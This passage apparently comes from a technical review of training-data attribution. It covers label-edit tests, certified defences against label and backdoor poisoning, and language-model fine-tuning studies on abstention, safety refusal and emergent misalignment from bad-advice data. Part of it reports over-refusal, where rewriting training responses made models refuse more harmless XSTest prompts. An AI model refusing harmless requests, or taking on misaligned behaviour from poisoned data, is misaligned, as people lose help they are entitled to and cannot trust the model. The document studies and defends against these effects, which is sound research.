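| 4 | 0.396 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.480 | 0.854 | 0.308 |

For the first applicant, the estimate falls below 0.5 after three edits, but the retrained model still gives 0.52, and it takes five edits to flip its prediction. For the second applicant, the search finds no set of edits, because switching all nine "good" labels lowers the estimate only to 0.75. However, retraining with the same five edits flips this prediction too.

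The formula makes two errors with opposite effects. It overstates how far the weight moves, as it did for the original ten-label model. It also treats the probability as a linear function of the log-odds, which understates the change for a test instance whose probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, a probability of 0.99 drops to 0.5 when the log-odds fall by 4.6, but the linear approximation puts the required fall at 49. For an applicant with a feature value of 1, the two errors cancel and every estimate is exact.

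Scoring the log-odds would remove the second error but leave the first. In this example, it would predict a flip after two edits for both applicants, which is too few. This mistake is easier to fix, though, because the analysts can retrain the model, see that the prediction hasn't flipped, and edit more labels from the list.

### How often the predicted flips happen

The paper tests the search on regularised logistic regression with five data sets. One is a table of 21,120 loan records. The other four consist of 6,920 film reviews, 11,678 student essays, 9,632 posts from a hate-speech collection and 18,000 tweets. For these texts, the features are either word counts or the output of the language model BERT. The classification threshold is 0.5 except for hate speech, where only 11 per cent of posts are positive and a threshold of 0.25 worked best on the training data.

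| Data set | Features | Search found a set | Prediction flipped after retraining | Share of found sets that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Table columns | 61% | 49% | 80% |
| Film reviews | Word counts | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| Essays | Word counts | 77% | 40% | 52% |
| Essays | BERT | 76% | 39% | 51% |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 99% | 87% | 87% |
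| Hate speech | BERT | 99% | 86% | 87% |
| Tweets | Word counts | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Tweets | BERT | 100% | 68% | 68% |

A set can exist even when the search finds none. Switching every training label in a two-class logistic regression reverses the sign of every parameter, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flips every prediction. The search found no set for 39 per cent of loan applicants and a quarter of essays, and these cases are therefore failures of the estimate. Many are probably confident predictions like the second applicant's. Confident predictions are likely for the essays because the essay models are 97 to 98 per cent accurate.

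The last column is the most direct evidence available on whether label edits have the predicted effect. The search stops as soon as its estimate crosses the threshold, so a set works roughly whenever the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. If the formula were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the effect, about half the sets would work, as happened with the essays. The higher rates elsewhere suggest that the formula more often underestimated it. Even a perfect success rate would not prove the scores accurate, because a formula that understated every effect tenfold would return sets far larger than necessary, and nearly all of them would work. Reporting the probabilities after retraining alongside the estimates would show how large the errors are.

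According to the abstract, relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of the training points can "always" flip a prediction. The table does not support this, since retraining confirmed a flip for only 39 to 87 per cent of test instances. In the body of the paper, the claim is limited to "many test points". On clean data, the average set for film reviews has 138.5 examples, just over 2 per cent of the 6,920 training examples, so some sets must be above the 2 per cent limit. Small flipping sets may exist for every prediction, but the experiment does not establish this.

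With word counts, Yang, Jain and Wallace found sets of training examples to remove for 99 per cent of tweets, and removing them flipped 91 per cent of the predictions, compared with 75 per cent for relabelling. Relabelling is the stronger intervention, so the relabelling search probably stopped too early on many tweets, unless the models in the two papers differ in some important setting. For essays, removal did worse than relabelling, flipping only 11 per cent of the predictions, mostly because the search seldom found a set.

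Their removal search also has a step that the relabelling search lacks. After finding a first set, it estimates what the model would be without those examples, rescores them, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average. The average set for film reviews fell from 247 examples to 151 with word counts, and the average set for essays fell from 484 to 135 with BERT features. Rescoring might shrink the relabelling sets too, though probably by less, because label edits in logistic regression interact only through the curvature of the loss.

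### Searching by retraining

For image classifiers, researchers have mostly chosen the size of the set by retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of eight list sizes and fitted a curve through the average margins. The curve could only fall as the number of edits grew, and they used the number at which it reached zero. The curve smooths out chance differences between runs, but the size it gives usually lies between two tested sizes and so needs a separate check, which a third of their removal sets failed.

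They also estimated the fewest removals needed without further training. Much like adding edit scores, this method adds up the highest attribution weights until the sum exceeds the test image's average margin. The estimates correlated strongly with the results from retraining, which suggests that additivity is a fair approximation for their networks, at least for ranking images by how fragile their predictions are.

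Singla and colleagues use bisection. They first relabel the longest list they consider, 1,280 images. If the test image is still classified correctly, they report that the support is larger than 1,280. Otherwise they try 640, then 320 if 640 is enough or 960 if it isn't, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven halvings narrow the range from 1,280 to 10. With five networks per step, this takes 35 networks for each test image, plus five for the opening check, compared with 160 for the fixed sizes.

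| Search | Training runs per test instance | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Adding scores | One, to check the result | Effects add up, and the scores have the right size |
| Fixed sizes | 160 networks | The margin falls steadily as the list grows |
| Bisection | 40 networks | Once a list flips the prediction, every longer list does too |

Singla and colleagues justify bisection by the additivity of many attribution scores, but a weaker condition is enough. If every edit on the list pushes the prediction in the same direction, a longer list can only push it further, even if the edits' effects differ in size or depend on one another. Boosted trees can violate this condition, because one more edit may change a split and send the test instance back to a leaf that favours the original class. Bisection could then return a list much longer than the shortest one that works. Its length would still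 be a valid upper bound, since retraining confirmed that the list flips the prediction.

Random variation between training runs is a greater threat to that confirmation. Bisection keeps the smallest size at which the networks misclassified the image, so it favours sizes that succeeded by chance. Training a few more networks with new seeds at the final size would guard against this.

Combining the approaches takes little computation when models train quickly. The summed scores give a starting size for the list, and retraining can then extend the list if the prediction holds or shorten it if the prediction flips. On the Taiwanese credit data, bisecting a list of 480 records takes nine retrainings of a boosted model, or 1.3 seconds. For the film reviews, the same procedure could turn many of the 28 per cent of sets that failed into confirmed upper bounds.

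### Set size as a measure of robustness

A prediction that flips after three label edits depends on those labels being right, whatever probability the model assigns to it. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* finds that the number of edits needed to flip a prediction is related to its predicted probability, but that one can't replace the other. On some data sets, the two follow each other closely. But in the hate-speech data, some highly confident predictions have small flipping sets, even though the straight-line estimate overstates the number of edits needed to flip a confident prediction.

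Set size also responds to label noise before accuracy does. The paper switches a growing share of the training labels, from none to 90 per cent. The average set shrinks as the noise rises to 50 per cent, while accuracy hardly falls until the noise passes 30 per cent. A simple vote among 100 similar training examples behaves in the same way:

| Labels switched at random | Vote | Majority still correct | Further edits needed to reverse it |
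|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 to 0 | Yes | 51 |
| 10% | 90 to 10 | Yes | 41 |
| 30% | 70 to 30 | Yes | 21 |
| 40% | 60 to 40 | Yes | 11 |

The size of the smallest set of label edits that flips a prediction depends on the model's margin, whereas accuracy depends only on which class the model favours. Beyond 50 per cent noise the sets grow again, because a training set with 90 per cent of its labels switched is like one with 10 per cent switched and the two classes swapped. The model's predictions are then wrong but hard to flip, so a large set shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

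Flipping a prediction generally takes more label edits with BERT features than with word counts for the same test texts, which the paper treats as evidence of greater robustness. But the comparison includes only texts whose predictions flipped with both kinds of features, so it leaves out any text for which the search failed with either.

When the set is small, analysts can read it. In one demonstration, the paper deliberately mislabels 1,000 of the hate-speech training posts. The resulting model classifies the harmless sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate, and correcting the label of just one of these posts, "TRUTH NO LIE.", flips the prediction. The two texts share no words, so a reader looking for similar posts would probably not have picked that one.

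A second demonstration plants a bias in the loan data by giving 40 per cent of the records a meaningless "tag X" and the rest "tag Y", then relabelling 90 per cent of the creditworthy tag X applicants as defaulters. For misclassified test applicants with tag X, these altered records make up an average of 60 per cent of the flipping set, compared with 23 per cent for tag Y. Half the original records are defaults, so altered records should make up about 26 per cent of the records now labelled "default". The tag X figure is more than twice what chance would give, while the tag Y figure is no higher than chance.

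### Lower bounds from certificates

A search can show that 60 edits are enough to flip a prediction, but not that 59 are too few. Research on defending models against label tampering provides a lower bound in the form of a certificate. The certificate guarantees that changing $r$ or fewer training labels won't alter a given prediction, so flipping it takes at least $r+1$ edits. This holds for any choice of new labels, so it also applies when the edits must use a fixed target label.

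The two bounds can be compared only if they describe the same model, trained the same way. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 label flips. Ilyas and colleagues needed only 35 to flip half of their CIFAR-10 predictions. These results are consistent because the certificate applies to a linear classifier built to resist label flips, while Ilyas and colleagues edited the labels used to train an ordinary neural network.

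Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier predicts whichever class would win a vote among models trained on randomly altered labels, with each label flipped with probability $q$. If the winning class has a share $p$ of the vote, the prediction is safe for any number of flips up to

$$r = \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\!\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

With $q = 0.1$, certifying just six flips requires all but about one in ten billion of the votes, which is infeasible to establish by training a sample of models. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead bound $p$ mathematically, using least-squares classifiers on fixed features, whose outputs are weighted sums of the training labels.

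They also attacked their own classifier to obtain upper bounds, which followed the certified lower bounds reasonably well. These bounds can be compared directly because they apply to the same model, whereas the figures in their better-known result, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, come from two different models. At most 23 flips changed over 99 per cent of an undefended model's predictions, while the defended model was guaranteed to stay correct on 81.3 per cent of test images with 23 flips.

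A certificate of this kind may fall well short of the true minimum. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived an exact certificate for support vector machines, classifiers that compare a test instance with the training examples through a kernel. They replaced the training problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, so that standard solvers can find the worst set of flips by solving a single optimisation problem. The result also applies to neural networks in the limit of infinite width, where they behave like kernel methods. But the computation is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

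Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made it fast by regularising the support vector machine so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and kernel values $Q_{t,i}$ between the test instance and each training example, the prediction is the sign of

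$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,Q_{t,i}$$

Switching one label changes the sum by twice that example's term and doesn't change the other terms, so the sort-and-add search's assumption of additivity holds exactly. Sorting the terms that support the prediction and switching the labels of the examples with the largest terms until it flips therefore gives the true minimum number of edits, and the upper and lower bounds are equal. Kernel regression works the same way with adjusted kernel values.

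On CIFAR-10, the method certified some test images against 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the training labels. The guarantee is for an infinitely wide network on top of features learned without labels. It holds only approximately for a finite-width network, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

For the logistic regressions in the relabelling experiments, a crude lower bound follows from the penalty on the parameters. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty, $m_e$ the test instance's log-odds, and $R$ the length of the longest training feature vector. Switching $k$ labels adds a push of at most $kR/n$ to the training gradient, and the penalty keeps the parameters from moving further than that push divided by $\lambda$. If the penalty covers every parameter and the threshold is 0.5, a flip therefore needs

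$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\, n\, |m_e|}{R\,\lVert x_e \rVert}$$

With 10,000 examples, feature vectors of length 1, $\lambda = 0.01$ and log-odds of 2, flipping the prediction takes at least 200 edits. The bound is too low to be useful when the penalty is weak, but it applies to the same model as the search, so the minimum number of edits lies between the bound and the number the search finds.

Large neural networks and boosted trees are harder. One approach is to split the training data without looking at the labels, train a model on each part, and let the models vote. Each label then affects only one vote. If 100 boosted-tree models vote 71 to 29, no 20 label edits can change the result. This guarantee assumes that a single edit can change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve on it by working out how many edits each model can withstand. For half of the correctly classified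 CIFAR-10 images, 10 models were then enough to guarantee that the prediction would survive 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gives a guarantee that allows changes to features as well as labels. It covers changes to 3.5 per cent of the training data when the task is to tell handwritten ones from sevens.

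These guarantees apply to the voting or noise-trained classifier, not to a single model trained on all the original data. For a single boosted-tree model trained with squared error, the AXIL weights give the effect of each label edit. Sorting and adding these effects gives the exact minimum number of edits needed to move a prediction past a threshold, as long as retraining keeps the same splits.

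## Rewriting responses: the same test for language models

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to act as an assistant. Each training example is an instruction with a written response, so there is no class label to switch. The nearest equivalent of a label edit is to keep the instruction and rewrite the response. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues tested influence rankings with such rewrites and compared rewriting examples with deleting them.

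Rewriting a response changes many labels at once, because every word in it is a label for the model to predict. The new response usually differs in length and style too. There is also no fixed list of alternatives, whereas a "good" credit risk can only become a "bad" one. The tester could replace a made-up answer with a correct answer, a refusal or an admission of ignorance, and has to pick the one that suits the behaviour under study.

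### From one prediction to a behaviour

Label-edit tests on classifiers usually measure the loss on one test instance at a time. Most tests on language models instead measure how often the model shows a certain behavior across hundreds of prompts. One ranking and one retraining then cover all the prompts, which makes the test practical.

But such a test provides little evidence about any single prediction. Suppose a training example raises the log-likelihood of the desired response by 0.3 on 200 prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on another 100. Its average effect is +0.1, so it gets the same score as an example that raises the log-likelihood by 0.1 on all 300, even though it is an opponent for a third of the prompts. A ranking can therefore do well on the test and still poorly explain why the model gave a particular answer.

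The score and the outcome also measure different things. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. A tiny change in the parameters either leaves this accuracy unchanged or makes it jump, so an influence function cannot use it. They therefore score training sentences by their effect on a smooth substitute, $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If edits change the substitute as predicted but not the behaviour, the method fails the test even though its estimate was right.

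### Deletion, upweighting and rewriting on the same examples

In an earlier study of language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and a loose connection between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Luo and colleagues asked whether the rankings had picked the wrong examples, or had picked the right ones but deleting and reweighting them had too little effect to show it.

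They chose abstention as the behaviour, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They tested four models with public parameters: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

1. They collected 300 questions that a model should not answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world, and paired each with a short abstaining response.
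2. They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on the average log-likelihood of those responses. The scores came from an influence function with EK-FAC, an approximation that splits the Hessian into pieces small enough to invert.
3. They took the 1,600 examples (2.5 per cent) at each end of the ranking. They called these "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful", because the scores only predict what the original responses do.
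4. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.
5. They did the same to matched random sets of examples.

In one supposedly helpful example, the response declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In a supposedly harmful one, the user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway. Luo and colleagues tested aligned rewriting, which encourages the behaviour, by replacing each response with one of 80 general statements of uncertainty. They also tested opposed rewriting, which discourages it.

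Deletion and upweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight or the number of examples (to 800 or 3,200) produced no clear pattern. Deletion shifts the later batches, but this cannot fully explain the results, because upweighting leaves every example in place and did no better.

Rewriting moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and larger budgets generally had larger effects. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after aligned rewriting.

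| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Supposedly helpful rewritten | Supposedly harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The fairest measure of the ranking is its selection advantage, the difference in effect between rewriting selected examples and rewriting random ones, because teaching a model to abstain on 1,600 random instructions can itself raise abstention, as it did on Gemma3-4B. The advantage ranges from about 2 to 16 percentage points. It is smallest for the supposedly harmful examples on Gemma3-4B, where rewriting random examples produced about three quarters of the gain over the unchanged model that rewriting selected ones did.

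A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score in this table, so wrong abstentions also matter. On Qwen3.5-2B, rewriting the supposedly harmful examples lowered precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, from 74.6 to 63.8 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so new mistakes on answerable questions roughly cancelled the gains on unanswerable ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still higher than after random rewriting for both groups on all four models.

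### Safety refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, with refusal of harmful requests as the behaviour. The next table shows the average score on five benchmarks of harmful prompts and the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Change | Examples | Harmful prompts, average of five | XSTest |
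|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.805 | 0.516 |
| Aligned rewriting | Supposedly helpful | 0.849 | 0.252 |
| Aligned rewriting | Supposedly harmful | 0.818 | 0.368 |
| Aligned rewriting | Random | 0.797 | 0.504 |
| Deletion | Supposedly helpful | 0.792 | 0.472 |
| Deletion | Supposedly harmful | 0.798 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.772 | 0.600 |

Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples raised the average on harmful prompts by 0.044 but cut the XSTest score by more than half, so it is a poor way to make a model safer. It still had far more effect than rewriting random examples, which barely changed either score.

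Deleting examples did not have the effects the ranking predicted. Removing the supposedly harmful examples slightly lowered average refusal instead of strengthening it. Removing the supposedly helpful ones weakened refusal less than removing random examples did, when it should have weakened it more. Opposed rewriting substantially weakened refusal, including when the examples were random.

Another column in the same results probably also reflects over-refusal. On harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, aligned rewriting of the supposedly helpful examples raised the score from 0.644 to 0.764, which is an improvement under Luo and colleagues' convention. But the score fell when rewriting discouraged refusal, as it would if a higher score meant more refusals.

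### Whether a larger effect validates the ranking

Luo and colleagues warn that their influence scores estimate the effect of giving the original response slightly more or less weight, not the effect of rewriting it. A new response has a different gradient, so a large effect after rewriting doesn't confirm the original estimate. Deletion and upweighting are much closer to the change the scores describe, and the scores did badly in those tests.

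With aligned rewriting, abstention rose whether the rewritten examples came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. An attribution method that got the sign of every score wrong would have selected the same two groups with top and bottom swapped, and rewriting either group would still have raised abstention more than rewriting random examples. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding examples that affect the behaviour, even if it cannot identify the direction of their effect.

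A comparison of selection methods on OLMo2-1B gave a similar result. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by the influence score, its absolute value, TRAK, several gradient measures, the example's loss, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to recognise unanswerable questions). Under aligned rewriting, the influence score and its absolute value had the largest effects at later stages of training, while most of the other methods stayed much closer to random selection. The sign thus added little in this setting, although the signed score had the largest lasting effect under opposed rewriting.

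The comparison is still good evidence that influence scores do more than find examples on the right topic. The probe finds questions that look unanswerable, but many of them already have abstaining responses, so aligned rewriting changes little, just as relabelling a record that already has the target label changes nothing. Influence scores found more examples with responses that rewriting could change. They also beat the plain product of gradients, which is the same calculation without the Hessian, so the Hessian approximation seems to have improved the selection.

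A stronger baseline, which the comparison did not include, would choose at random from the unanswerable questions whose responses fail to abstain. A language model could find these by reading the data, without any gradients. If rewriting their responses worked as well as rewriting the influence-selected ones, the whole advantage of influence selection would come from choosing relevant examples whose responses had room to change.

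Some of the advantage does seem to come from properties of the examples that matter across models. When Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples generally still worked much better than rewriting random ones, and sometimes better than rewriting examples chosen with the model's own ranking. But the effects were specific to the target questions. The largest gains came on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two types that made up most of the 300 target questions. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting selected examples did not consistently work better than rewriting random ones.

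A more direct test would rank examples by the predicted effect of rewriting them. Luo and colleagues did part of this calculation when they rescored the selected examples with their new responses, keeping the model, the Hessian and the target fixed. Scores in all the groups moved towards more abstention, and those of the supposedly harmful examples moved furthest. The difference between the new and old scores is the language-model version of the edit score, up to its sign convention. It fits the abstention results on three of the four models, where rewriting the supposedly harmful examples had the larger effect, but not the abstention results on Gemma3-4B or the safety-refusal results. Luo and colleagues used the difference only to study examples they had already selected. The more direct test would rank all 64,000 examples by it and rewrite the top 1,600.

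Reading the selected examples is no substitute for such a test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions found those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. Dai and colleagues similarly found that, for 14 of their 15 grammatical phenomena, fewer than 19 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences were direct examples. A reader might think the rest were selected by mistake, but retraining without them damaged the model's grammar.

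### Why filtering often fails

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, also reported disappointing results from deleting attributed data. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, refusal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10 or 25 per cent of documents according to several attribution methods, including EK-FAC, probes and a language model that read and rated every document. Except for refusal, these removals were mostly no better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

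They checked their methods on a mixture of 12,000 documents that contained a known cause of harmful answers. Half of the documents gave reckless financial advice, and training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each method removed 6,000 documents.

| Documents removed by | Share of the bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
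|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Model activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

With 800 answers per condition, sampling error alone could explain the gap between EK-FAC and random choice. EK-FAC's failure on the broad behaviours may therefore be due to the method itself. That explanation doesn't fit the probe and the judge, which succeeded in this check but failed on most of the other behaviours. However, the check removed half the data and tested a behaviour with a concentrated cause, so it does not show that the methods can find a weak cause within a 10 per cent budget.

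Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the partly trained model had already learned most of these behaviours as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings the character out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same behaviours but did not increase refusal. If any large enough subset of the data has the same effect, no small subset is necessary, so a correct attribution method should find little to remove.

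In the comments, one reader pointed out that the earlier training already included data much like the fine-tuning set. Rosser and Lee agreed, and said this was why they had repeated part of the experiment starting from an earlier version of the model. Filtering worked somewhat better in that repeat, especially for validating feelings. Another reader argued that the results do not apply to filtering data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and Rosser and Lee accepted this too.

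The most relevant objection concerned an experiment in which Rosser and Lee edited training documents rather than removing them. They stripped out the bold markers and found that the model used bold just as often, which is a counterexample to the idea that editing works where deletion fails. A reader attempted a quick replication and reported that removing bold did help if one chose the right documents. The reader also found bold in 69 per cent of the starting model's answers, compared with 29 per cent in the original experiment, possibly because the questions were different. If the higher figure is right, much less of the model's use of bold came from fine-tuning. The reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, so the question remains open.

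In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the effects of replacing responses and deleting examples. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from a larger Gemini model, and the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, the Gemini response, the response in the OLMo data set, or both mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini responses to those prompts with the OLMo ones eliminated the confusion, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The team chose the prompts by guessing what might matter, so the experiment doesn't test attribution methods. But as in the tests on image classifiers, training on contrary evidence changed the model more than removing evidence did.

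### When deletion does work

Filtering can work when the model learns the behaviour from the data that the tester filters. Dai and colleagues trained models with 67 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia sentences. For each grammatical phenomenon, they set aside the direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the data. For all 15 phenomena and all five starting models, this lowered accuracy more than removing matched random sentences did, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Luo and colleagues changed the same share of their data, so the small share alone does not explain why deletion failed for them.

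In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found smaller but clear effects in fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20 per cent of examples lowered this to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. Random removal made little difference. They trained 12 models for each condition, with different starting values and data orders, so chance is a less likely explanation.

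Paulo and colleagues also tested the middle of the ranking. They divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment generally rose with the group's score, though not at every step. This test is better evidence for the ranking than rewriting both extremes, because it keeps the original responses and checks whether the order is right.

Part of their success may come from how they defined the target. They compared misaligned answers with better answers to the same question, so that features common to all answers would cancel out. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces individual test answers with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept. In tests on emergent misalignment, this filtered out the responsible data better than standard influence functions did, using the same amount of compute. A deletion test may therefore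 fail because of a poorly chosen target or a poor attribution method.

Preference training allows an edit much closer to switching a class label. Each example contains two responses and a label marking the better one, so the tester can reverse the label without writing anything new. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used a probe-based method to find the pairs behind an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, and switching their labels reduced it by 78 per cent. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* shows that the behaviour had increased sharply during preference training, which helps explain why removal worked so well. Because removal had such a large effect, switching the labels could improve on it by at most 37 percentage points.
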